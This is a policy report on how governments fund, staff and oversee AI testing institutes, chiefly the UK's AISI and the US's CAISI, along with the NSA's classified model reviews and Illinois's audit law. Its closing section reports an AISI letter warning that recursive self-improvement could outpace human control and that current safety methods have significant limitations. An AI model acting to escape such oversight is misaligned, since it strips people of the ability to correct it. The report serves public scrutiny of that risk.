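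President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave the NSA a large role in June 2026. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to design classified tests of models' hacking ability and a voluntary scheme for developers. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model." A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

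In August the White House told developers that the scheme would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). This is a large gap because, if testers find a problem late, a developer can withdraw a closed model but can't recall an open-weight one that thousands of people have already copied.

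Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check how the scheme works, including whether it is as voluntary as the order says. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that classification lets the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public. VandeHei reports that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several," and compares this to a secret regulatory regime. By July the White House was also deciding which companies could use some new models, according to Constantin (2026).

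Published results have practical uses that a classified programme loses. After reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House in protest. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) argued that CAISI had helped American businesses avoid models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek by publishing serious security flaws in them. He called the NSA's expertise critical and wanted the two agencies to work together, with CAISI publishing as much as possible.

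The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it wants to use the models it reviews. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to all of them. Defense One relays reports that the NSA was already testing Anthropic's Mythos on American military networks and measuring how well it could find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, said it would be "insane" not to give the agency the most capable hacking tools, according to an earlier Defense One report (2026). He may well be right, but an agency that benefits from a model's hacking skill is badly placed to judge alone whether that skill is too dangerous to release. The WannaCry attack spread through a Windows flaw that the NSA had found and kept for its own use until someone leaked the agency's tool for exploiting it.

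The best reply from supporters of a civilian institute is that no single agency has all the knowledge that testers need. Uren (2026) makes this argument in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, pointing out that the NSA does not specialise in biological or chemical weapons. Uren thinks that intelligence agencies should help to assess models but should not control the process. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, doubts that the security agencies have the capacity to do this work. CISA has lost a third of its staff, the White House has proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million, and the NSA lost senior leaders in a political purge in 2025.

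AISI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra is evidence that a government can publish the main result of a sensitive cyber test. The public learned a lot about the danger from the success rate and cost of the attacks, and publishing those figures didn't help anyone break into a real network. But even a hint about the encryption findings could have helped an attacker. The main question is how often findings are that sensitive, and outsiders can't know. Reviewers with security clearance, perhaps from the congressional intelligence committees, could compare the NSA's results with CAISI's on the same models. They would need to find out whether the classified tests found dangers that the others missed, and how many of the findings still needed to be secret a few months later.

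### Private auditors and the Illinois law

Governments require listed companies to hire private accountants to audit their accounts, and they set rules for those accountants. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed something similar for AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). A government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private firms to achieve them, and AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of those firms. The firms would compete to find better methods, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that did poor work.

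The main attraction of private auditors is staffing. A private firm can match the salaries that AI companies pay, hire without civil service rules and open a second office when demand grows. It also doesn't report to a minister. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Britain's AI assurance industry, which covers testing and related services, already supports 12,500 jobs, and the government thinks it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. That forecast comes from a government that wants the industry to grow. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also credit AISI with attracting top technical staff on lower pay, which weakens the salary argument.

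Illinois will provide the first real trial of mandatory independent audits. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California and New York have similar AI safety laws but do not require such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

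Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each developer writes and publishes its own framework for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, explains any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. The act does not require the auditor to test a model, and a developer with a weak framework could follow it faithfully and get a good report. AISI's test measured what GPT-6.2 Astra could do to a company network, which an audit of this kind would not have done.

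Developers will be legally required to show auditors all the materials they reasonably need, a right of access that AISI lacks. But a developer can make auditors work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report, redacted to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy.

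If a developer skips the audit or breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and bad publicity may matter more than the fine.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The act forbids either side to have a financial interest in the other and bans payments that depend on the result, but an auditor who writes a harsh report can still lose next year's contract. Since only a handful of companies will need these audits, one lost client could be a large part of the firm's income. The act does not require developers to change auditors after a few years, and it does not create a licence that the state could withdraw.

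Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that how private auditors are chosen, paid and checked matters a great deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues, describes an experiment there. Under the ordinary system, auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and the factories then polluted less.

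An AI audit involves more judgement than a pollution reading, so repeat checks would be harder. Illinois could still copy most of the Gujarat design. The act already charges large developers a share of the state's administrative costs, and legislators could extend the charge to cover auditors' fees and let a state agency assign the auditors. A public body could also inspect the audit firms, as Congress required for accountancy in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, which had also paid its auditor large consulting fees.

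OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reports. They may want outside checks, but they may also prefer checks they find tolerable, so their support is weak evidence that the law is good. The technology trade group CCIA objected that no credible market of independent AI auditors exists yet, according to Tech Jack Solutions. If that is still true in 2028, developers will be choosing among a few inexperienced firms.

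Supporters of a public institute reply that private auditors still need the state to decide what a good test is and notice when auditors go easy on their clients, because a firm that sells audits can't credibly do this for its own industry. Some tests also draw on secret weapons knowledge, but this is a smaller problem because governments already clear defence contractors to handle secrets. If the Illinois reports keep showing full compliance while public testers, whistleblowers and journalists find serious breaches at the same companies, that would suggest that payment by developers biases the auditors. A fairer comparison would have two teams audit the same company, one paid by the developer and the other by the state.

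### Mixed designs

Most governments that test AI models already combine these approaches to some degree. In Britain, AISI studies the models and sector regulators apply the law. A government witness said that AISI often speaks to staff at Ofcom, the communications regulator. In a fuller version of this design, if AISI found a trick that defeats a model's safeguards, regulators would ask banks, hospitals or online platforms whether they had protected themselves against it. Regulators would not each need their own testing team, and they could use their legal powers to act on AISI's findings without AISI becoming a regulator. But AISI would need permission to share what it learns. If its agreements with developers kept the results confidential, regulators might receive only general warnings.

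The American version brings in specialists from other agencies through a taskforce called TRAINS. The US AI Safety Institute set it up in late 2024 with experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026 it had members from more than ten agencies. This largely answers Uren's point about expertise, since the Energy Department has nuclear weapons experts and the health institutes have biologists. It would also allow a sensible split in which the NSA keeps the most dangerous cyber results secret and CAISI publishes the rest. But the taskforce can't protect CAISI's right to publish if the White House, which directs all of these agencies, objects.

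Private firms would do most of the routine work under the plan that Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose for Britain. AISI would maintain the testing software and help to set the requirements, and the national accreditation service would certify firms that met them. Those firms could then test AI systems for government departments and for companies that run critical infrastructure, while AISI kept its scarce staff for the hardest problems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the plan would take AISI beyond its present remit, and it would need a political decision. AISI would also have to help a British industry grow while setting its standards, and might hesitate to set a standard that most of the industry would fail.

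The European Union's AI Office handles both testing and enforcement, so test results don't have to be passed to a separate regulator, but the testers are part of the regulator. A smaller change might be enough in Britain. Parliament could give sector regulators the right to request tests from AISI and see the results in confidence, and require them to pay part of the cost. AISI would then depend less on one minister's budget, and several regulators would notice if someone stopped it from reporting.

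## How much governments spend, and who controls the money

AISI gets more public money than any other national institute with a published budget. It has £60 million for the 2026/27 financial year, not counting any of the extra money ministers announced in October 2026. Congress allowed CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Several other governments publish no separate figure for their institutes. Even the British and American figures may overstate spending, because politicians often announce the same money twice and an institute may spend less than its legislature allows.

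### AISI's budget to 2030

The British government put £100 million into the 2023 taskforce that became AISI, and separately promised to keep yearly funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030. CFG lists the £100 million as "funding secured until 2030", which could wrongly suggest that it had to last seven years.

In October 2025 Britain's science and technology department set out its spending plans to the end of the decade (DSIT, 2025). AISI would get £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, to maintain its current operations. That is a 9 per cent cut before inflation. Over the same period, the annual budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds risky long-term science, would grow from £184 million to £400 million. AISI's £240 million for the four years is about 0.4 per cent of the department's research budget.

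Ministers had already announced the £240 million in the Spending Review of June 2025, as part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Adding the two announcements together would count the same money twice.

AISI has its own line in the plan but not a dedicated budget, because DSIT can still move the money. The department calls its figures a guide and says it may shift funds between years, reallocate underspends and cut back work that is not delivering as expected.

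On 23 October 2026, five days before the annual Budget, the government promised AISI an additional £120 million. The package also included £100 million for a national AI biosecurity laboratory, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a 30 November statement from the Prime Minister's Office, says the Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

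AISI's £120 million appears to be the testing part of the £500 million, or about a quarter of it. That leaves £280 million for cyber defence and public services if the £500 million also includes the biosecurity laboratory, and £380 million if it does not. The Prime Minister's Office does not say which is correct. It also mentions £200 million from the last Spending Review, which does not match AISI's £240 million and so must cover other work or a different set of years. The £500 million and £200 million add up to £700 million, but AISI will not receive all of it.

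Neither announcement gives the period for the £120 million. The money would raise AISI's budget to £100 million a year if spread over the three financial years from April 2027, or to £90 million a year if spread over four years from April 2026. If AISI had to spend it all in 2027/28, it would have £180 million that year and £60 million the next, which would be a poor basis for hiring permanent staff.

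AISI's workload is growing too. In the same statement, Andy Burnham, the prime minister, offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies, and promised the institute would publish details of new international standards. The flat £60 million was meant to pay for the work AISI was already doing in 2025.

### What Congress allows CAISI

Congress funds CAISI one year at a time. For fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), lawmakers told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on its AI research and "up to" $10 million on CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. NIST could therefore spend less than $10 million on CAISI and still comply. The instructions are in an explanatory statement that accompanies the law. Agencies normally follow such instructions, but these statements are less binding than the law itself.

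CAISI also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Other figures for fiscal 2026 are higher. NIST's budget documents use a base of $11 million, and IFP estimated about $15 million. NIST's leaders can add money from their general research funds, which might explain the gap, but no public account reconciles the three numbers.

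Agencies also do not always spend their full budgets. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* reports that the agency had $51 million for all its AI work in fiscal 2025 but committed only $38 million, and that it had 81 posts but the equivalent of 67 full-time staff. It planned to catch up in 2026 by committing $70 million, more than the $56 million in new funding. NIST does not give separate figures for CAISI, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay occurred there.

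For fiscal 2027 the Trump administration asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI, an increase of $16 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. NIST promised to publish eight test reports in 2027 with the extra money and four without it, rising to twelve with it and five without it by 2029. Developers release significant models more often than that, although CAISI could test some of them without publishing the results.

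The administration wanted to expand CAISI while shrinking NIST, the agency that houses it. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) puts the proposed cut to NIST at 54 per cent, from $1.85 billion to $854 million. That overstates the change, because $663 million of the 2026 budget was for one-off projects chosen by members of Congress. Without those projects, the cut is about 28 per cent. The proposal would still cut NIST's biotechnology research by a third or more, and CAISI may need biologists to help it judge whether a model could assist a biological attack.

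Congress had not settled the matter by late November. The House Appropriations Committee passed its bill 32 to 28, according to the University of Washington's *CJS Bill Clears House Appropriations Committee*. The bill would give NIST's research programmes $725 million, not counting local projects, and House Appropriations Committee Democrats put the cut at $119 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version on 12 November. The Republican majority's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole but no sum for CAISI. The longer statement that accompanies the bill would normally include any such sum.

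Until the two chambers agree, agencies are operating under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Under a stopgap, agencies usually stay at the previous year's funding level and cannot start new programmes. CAISI may therefore be unable to advertise the 34 new posts in the president's request until well into fiscal 2027.

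A separate bill from Representative Obernolte would put CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, but the appropriations committees would still have to provide the money each year. In June 2026 Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed, Roll Call reports. Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, also wanted a higher figure. At a hearing in July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that CAISI could use more resources. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had said she would have backed the $100 million, according to FedScoop.

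### Nine institutes, and whose money is new

The European Union, Canada and Singapore have published sums, but these cover different kinds of funding. The European Commission started the AI Office with €46.5 million reallocated from existing budgets. Canada's 2024 federal budget provided C$50 million over five years. Singapore's S$50 million was a 2022 grant to the Digital Trust Centre, a research body that the government later named as its safety institute. CFG could not establish how much of that grant was left by 2024.

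Three other governments built their institutes out of bodies or programmes that already had budgets. South Korea opened its institute inside a state electronics research centre in November 2024 and planned for about 30 staff. India's institute belongs to a national AI programme worth more than 100 billion rupees. The government set aside about 200 million rupees of that (around $2.5 million) for "safe and trusted AI" over five years. France formed its institute in January 2025 by linking several state laboratories and agencies, without creating a new legal body.

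| Institute | Published sum and period | New or existing money | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | £66m in 2025/26; £60m a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30; further £120m, period not stated | £240m of it announced twice; £120m described as additional | More than 100 technical staff | DSIT; Hürriyet Daily News; AISI for staff |
| US: CAISI | Up to $10m for fiscal 2026 | Part of NIST's research funding | No separate figure; 93 posts for all AI work at NIST | Federal Budget IQ; NIST |
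| EU: AI Office | €46.5m for setting up, 2024 | Moved from existing budgets | About 140 planned in 2024, including enforcement staff | CFG; European Commission for staff |
| Canada | C$50m over five years from 2024 | Allocated in the 2024 federal budget | No confirmed figure | CFG |
| Japan | Unclear in 2024 | Unclear; based in an existing IT agency | No confirmed figure | CFG |
| South Korea | No confirmed figure | Based in an existing research centre | About 30 planned in 2024 | South Korean government |
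| Singapore | S$50m grant, 2022 | Predates the institute | No confirmed figure | CFG |
| India | No separate figure; about ₹200m over five years for related work | Part of a national AI programme | No confirmed figure | Indian government |
| France | Unclear in 2024 | Existing laboratories and agencies | No confirmed figure | CFG |

Relabelled money can still pay for useful work. A French state laboratory with experienced testers may achieve more than a new office with a larger announced budget and no staff. But a total made up of relabelled money is a poor measure of how much more a government is doing. It also gives outsiders no baseline, so they may not notice if the host body later reduces its AI work.

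The table also leaves out a lot of broader AI security spending. The Senate bill would give $414 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which polices American technology exports, including advanced AI chips. That is about fifteen times what the president requested for CAISI, in the same department. Intelligence agencies' work on AI is mostly secret. Governments may therefore spend far more on keeping AI away from rivals than on finding out what it can do, though nobody outside government can check the total.

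### Comparing the British and American sums

If AISI spent evenly through each financial year, it had about $85 million in American fiscal 2026, while CAISI had at most $10 million. American fiscal 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026, which covers half of Britain's 2025/26 financial year and half of 2026/27. AISI's budget for those months was therefore half of £66 million plus half of £60 million, or £63 million. The dollar figure uses a rate of about $1.34 to the pound, based on Hürriyet Daily News's conversion of £120 million to $161 million in October 2026.

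AISI's budget is more than eight times CAISI's, even though Britain's economy is much smaller than America's, which is some evidence of different political priorities. The ratio is a weaker guide to how much testing each institute can do. CAISI can borrow specialists from other agencies through its TRAINS taskforce, and AISI can use publicly funded supercomputers that are not paid for from its £60 million. British public salaries are also lower, so a dollar buys more of a researcher's time in London than in Washington. If Congress grants the full $27 million for fiscal 2027, the ratio will fall to three to one, not counting AISI's new money.

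AISI's budget is flat at £60 million a year, so inflation will reduce its real value every year. At the Bank of England's 2 per cent target, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026/27. At 3 per cent it would buy what £54.9 million buys, and the institute would lose about £10 million of purchasing power in total over the four years. The 2029/30 budget would be worth 16 per cent less in real terms than the £66 million of 2025/26 if inflation were 2 per cent, and 19 per cent less if it were 3 per cent.

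General inflation probably understates the problem. If the pay AISI needs to offer skilled researchers rose by 10 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would hire as many as £45 million does in 2026/27. If AISI received the extra £120 million over three years, it would more than make up for this, but ministers would have to find more money after that.

The companies that AISI tests have far larger budgets. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing alone in 2024, more than 80 times AISI's whole budget for fiscal 2026 and about 700 times CAISI's. OpenAI has grown a great deal since then. No institute can therefore train a rival model to learn how the best ones work, or outbid the companies for researchers.

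However, testing a finished model costs much less than building one. AISI's 12 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra on its simulated network cost a median of $168 each in computing, or roughly $2,000 in total. The expensive part was building the network, which took AISI and SpecterOps five months. OpenAI's total spending is therefore a poor guide to whether AISI can afford to test the company's models.

Safety bodies in older industries give a better idea of what a government will pay for. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about $944 million in fiscal 2024, roughly eleven times AISI's budget, but it licenses reactors and keeps inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and no AI institute has comparable duties. The National Transportation Safety Board is a closer match because it has no regulatory powers. It had about $140 million that year, and AISI would have about $134 million a year if its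 new money covers three years. But the board investigates well over a thousand accidents a year, far more than the number of AI models that need careful testing, so similar budgets would not mean the two bodies were equally well funded.

### How each kind of funding affects independence

Annual appropriations give legislators a regular chance to question an institute's work and to punish the institute for it. An institute that publishes an embarrassing report in May could have its budget cut in October. Annual funding also makes it hard for an institute to offer researchers secure jobs or sign long contracts.

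Congress can soften this without giving up its yearly vote. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft of the fiscal 2027 bill, keeps $102 million of the trade promotion agency's money available until September 2028 and sets no expiry date on $94 million for the export control bureau. A similar clause for CAISI would let it finish a long project even if next year's budget were late. The clause would not stop the president's officials from delaying the money, which has worried Congress across the science agencies. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation, the Senate bills address this with stronger requirements to report spending plans.

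Conditions on funding can also affect what an institute publishes. NIST said in its 2027 request that it would follow new government-wide guidance on grants. The guidance bars the use of federal funds to publish research results unless a statute specifically requires publication or a federal agency approves it in advance. Its stated purpose is to save money. Depending on how officials apply the guidance, an agency could refuse to let a researcher use a federal grant to pay a journal's fees for a paper on AI risks, even if the budget increased.

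**Multi-year settlements** protect an institute from a single bad budget year, so AISI can plan for 2029 in a way that CAISI cannot. But a British settlement is a plan between the Treasury and a department, and it gives the institute no legal claim to the money. Ministers can reopen it at the next Budget, as they did in AISI's favour in October 2026, and they could as easily cut it. The Treasury moved over a third of the National Cyber Security Programme's early funding elsewhere, even though that programme also had a named multi-year budget.

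A long settlement can also lock in a mistake. In 2025 officials chose a flat £60 million when few of them expected AI to advance as fast as it has, and the institute needed a new funding decision within a year. A better settlement would set a minimum for several years, adjust it for inflation and let ministers add to it.

**Industry levies** make companies pay for their own oversight. The best-known example is in American nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges companies more than $300 an hour to review an application or inspect a site. It also charges licence holders an annual fee, about $5 million for a power reactor. In fiscal 2024 these fees covered more than four fifths of the commission's budget.

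Congress still decides each year how much the commission may spend, and the fees repay most of that sum. A reactor owner can't punish the commission by withholding payment, because the owner needs a licence to run the reactor. The fees save taxpayers money and leave lawmakers with less to gain from cutting the budget.

But companies that pay for a regulator have a strong reason to complain about its costs. When some reactors closed, the owners of the rest faced a larger share of the commission's costs, and the industry pressed Congress for limits. A law that took effect in 2019 capped the annual fee for reactors, and another in 2024 lowered the hourly charge for companies that want to build advanced ones. Fee funding also did not stop President Trump from dismissing one of the commission's leaders, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

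An AI levy would work differently, because CAISI and AISI do not issue licences. If an institute charged for each test, developers would become its customers, and a developer that disliked the last report could decline the next test and also save money. The law would have to require every large developer to pay the levy, whether or not the institute tested its models. Shared equally among five developers, a $100 million budget would cost each $20 million, less than 0.3 per cent of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on computing in 2024. They could easily afford it, but with so few payers, each would have a lot of influence over how lawmakers designed the charge, and if one left the market, the others would have to pay more.

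Congress would also need to let CAISI keep the fees it collects. American agencies normally have to hand such money to the Treasury. The Senate's draft makes an exception for the trade promotion agency, which may keep and use $12 million in fees within its budget of $590 million. Congress could write a similar exception for CAISI, with the fees going through NIST, and still control the total.

**Donations** are the riskiest of these methods for independence, because a donor can stop giving at any time. Even a small gift can matter if it pays for the only team working on a subject. A gift of £5 million would be 8 per cent of AISI's yearly budget, and staff whose jobs depended on it might be reluctant to criticise the donor. Gifts of computing time raise the same problem. Donations are a poor way to pay the people who judge the donors' models. They may be acceptable for equipment or shared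 research whose results everyone can see, and companies are contributing to Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory.

For an institute that tests a few powerful companies, the best arrangement would probably combine a minimum budget, set in law for several years, with a compulsory levy that the companies pay to the treasury first. No company could then decide how much the institute received. The legislature could still cut the minimum, but only openly, and a minister could not cut it alone.

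### What an adequate budget would be

NIST wants to fill most of its 34 new posts at two senior grades, with salaries of about $144,000 and $169,000. It expects the equivalent of 25 people to be working in the first year, at a cost of $5.1 million including benefits, or less than a third of the $16 million increase. The rest would pay for research contracts ($3 million), other outside services ($2.1 million), equipment ($1.8 million) and other items. The whole increase works out at about $470,000 per post, compared with IFP's allowance of $350,000 per employee.

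By these two ratios, the House bill's $20 million would support roughly 42 to 57 people, the president's $27 million 57 to 77, and Obernolte's $100 million 210 to 290. The higher figures apply if IFP's allowance covers everything an employee needs and no money goes to large computing projects. The lower figures apply if all of CAISI needs as many contracts and as much equipment per post as its expansion does, an assumption that may be too pessimistic.

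More money would not raise salaries much, since federal rules limit them. FedScoop reported that Kratsios told Congress CAISI should attract talented people for "tours of duty," after which they would presumably return to better-paid work. That is a sensible plan for specialists, but an institute that loses its staff every two years must keep paying to train replacements. Obernolte's bill also caps how many "critical technical experts" CAISI can hire. He proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too, so even a much larger budget might not have brought in many more of the people CAISI most needs.

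Computing costs depend on what an institute does with a model. Suppose it ran 30 tasks ten times each on ten models in a year, and each run cost $168, as an attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra did. Those 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000, which AISI could easily afford and CAISI could just about manage. Costs will rise as models work for longer on harder tasks, although the price of a given amount of computing tends to fall. Training or modifying large models for research could cost many times more. So could testing open-weight models, since the institute may have to run them on its own machines.

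Secure facilities are harder to price. Classified tests need approved rooms, computers cut off from the internet and staff with clearances, and the cost depends mostly on whether another agency will lend them. NIST's requested increase for CAISI includes no money for land or buildings, which suggests that CAISI would use existing government facilities. An institute outside government would have to pay for its own secure rooms or depend on an agency for access, and that agency could then decide which tests took place.

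The American estimates fall into two groups. The president's $27 million is close to IFP's $26 million for a limited CAISI. IFP's $84 million for the full list of tasks and Obernolte's $100 million are close to AISI's current budget of about $80 million. That agreement is weak evidence that the amount is right, because IFP used AISI as one of its comparisons, and lawmakers may have done the same. If AISI is too small for its work, all these estimates are too low.

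On this evidence, CAISI's $10 million is inadequate for the duties the administration has given it, and $27 million would pay for only part of them. AISI's position is harder to judge, because ministers keep adding to its work and have not said how long its new money must last. Both institutes could help by publishing how many models developers offered them each year, how many they tested before release, and which tests they skipped for lack of staff, computing or secure rooms. Legislators could then fund the missing work or openly decide against it.

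## The United Kingdom: an institute inside a government department

AISI has no statute of its own, so ministers can move it, rename it or give it new work without asking Parliament. Until July 2026, it was a directorate within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that month, broke up DSIT and gave responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of the government.

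Angela Smith, the Leader of the House of Lords, announced the reorganisation in a written statement on 21 July. Markson (2026) reports in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* that it was to take practical effect the same day where possible. A British government usually lays an order before Parliament to transfer a minister's legal powers, but AISI had no legal powers to transfer.

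Official announcements describe AISI's new home in two ways. *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, places it in the Cabinet Office. *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), a Cabinet Office press release issued two days later, places it in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. These descriptions are compatible because the new office combines Burnham's Downing Street staff with the core of the Cabinet Office. In late 2026, AISI's home page still called it a directorate of DSIT.

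The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister, and also to the officials whose job is to promote AI. The same office houses the AI Taskforce, which Burnham set up to speed economic growth and get public services to use AI. Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to Burnham, while Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads its work. If AISI found a serious fault in a model the taskforce was giving to civil servants, it would have to tell the ministers responsible for the rollout. AISI had a similar problem before the move, because DSIT also promoted the technology industry.

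Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Britain is run, thinks the break-up was a mistake. Dunlop argues in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that DSIT could consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's own digital services. Narayan now divides his time between two departments, and neither runs the Government Digital Service, which builds those services. Dunlop adds that reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity, and that DSIT had only just recovered from the last one.

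Parliament's oversight also became less straightforward. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the most detailed recent report on AI safety, but it scrutinises a department that does not host AISI. A different committee scrutinises the Cabinet Office, though the business committee can still call AISI's staff as witnesses. DSIT had planned AISI's budget of £60 million a year and could have moved the money to other work. The July announcements do not mention this budget.

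AISI gained a more powerful patron in the reorganisation, but Burnham could have closed the institute with the same kind of written statement.

### What the startup model bought

AISI calls itself "a startup in government". In 2023 that meant that Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the original taskforce, reported directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary. Most heads of government units report to a minister through several layers of officials, any of whom can delay a decision.

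As part of a government department, AISI also came under civil service hiring rules. By law, British departments must normally appoint civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition, which can take months. The Civil Service Commission, which enforces this rule, can allow exceptions for urgent or highly specialised posts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri praise AISI's hiring and point to the commission's support for urgent, specialist recruitment.

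AISI pays well by civil service standards. In 2025 it advertised jobs at up to £145,000 a year, more than half of which was a technical allowance on top of an ordinary civil service salary. The allowance lets AISI compete for researchers without raising pay for everyone at the same grade. Frontier developers can offer several times as much, so the allowance mostly helps recruit people who already want to work for the government.

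AISI grew quickly. By May 2024, 13 months after the government announced the taskforce, it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. By comparison, an American research centre of the kind the Federation of American Scientists proposes would need about 18 months just to open. By October 2026, AISI had over a hundred technical experts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also report that its tests of unreleased models have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

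But AISI depends on the special treatment that made it fast, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the people who grant it. Open competition slows hiring but also stops ministers from giving jobs to their friends, so every exception weakens that protection a little. A future government could withdraw the pay allowance, which is an administrative arrangement. There is no sign that ministers have used the exceptions or the allowance to reward or punish anyone at AISI.

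### From "safety" to "security"

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Three days earlier Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. The timing made it easy to see the new name as a concession to Washington, though Kyle did not present it as one.

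Under the announced plans, AISI would also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study crimes such as fraud and the production of child abuse images. It would work more closely with the defence ministry's scientists. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, a change that the Ada Lovelace Institute and Full Fact criticised.

AISI's record before the change mostly supports Kyle's claim that the new name matched the staff's existing priorities. In May 2024, nine months before the renaming, the institute published results from its tests of public models. The tests covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of the models' safeguards, and the models' ability to act on their own, but not bias. Hogarth, who was still the chair, also said the institute had focused on security from the start.

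AISI also kept some research outside a narrow definition of security. In December 2025 its researchers and their colleagues published a study in *Science* of how well chatbots change people's political opinions, based on conversations with nearly 77,000 people. They found that methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The study's publication suggests that ministers had not made AISI drop all work on political speech.

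The renaming therefore seems to have changed AISI's research less than its critics feared. It did more to close off future work, because a researcher who wanted to test models for racial bias after February 2025 would have had to argue against a minister's public statement. It also showed that a minister can set AISI's remit. Kyle narrowed it in a press release, with the support of AISI's chair, and a minister could narrow it further or widen it in the same way.

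### The letter of 29 November 2026

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned Burnham on a Sunday that people might lose the ability to control AI. The day before, Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about what they were seeing in their research. On Monday he took the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister a few times a year.

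The directors worried most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones, and the directors wrote that full self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months," according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They believed AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, but said they were highly uncertain.

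AISI's directors were firmer about the methods that developers use to keep models safe. They wrote that these have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable evidence they will be good enough for much more capable models. The methods may still work, but a developer that builds such a model would be relying on techniques that nobody has shown to work at that level. The directors are in a good position to judge this because AISI has tested models from several developers and seen many safeguards fail, although they can't see everything the companies know.

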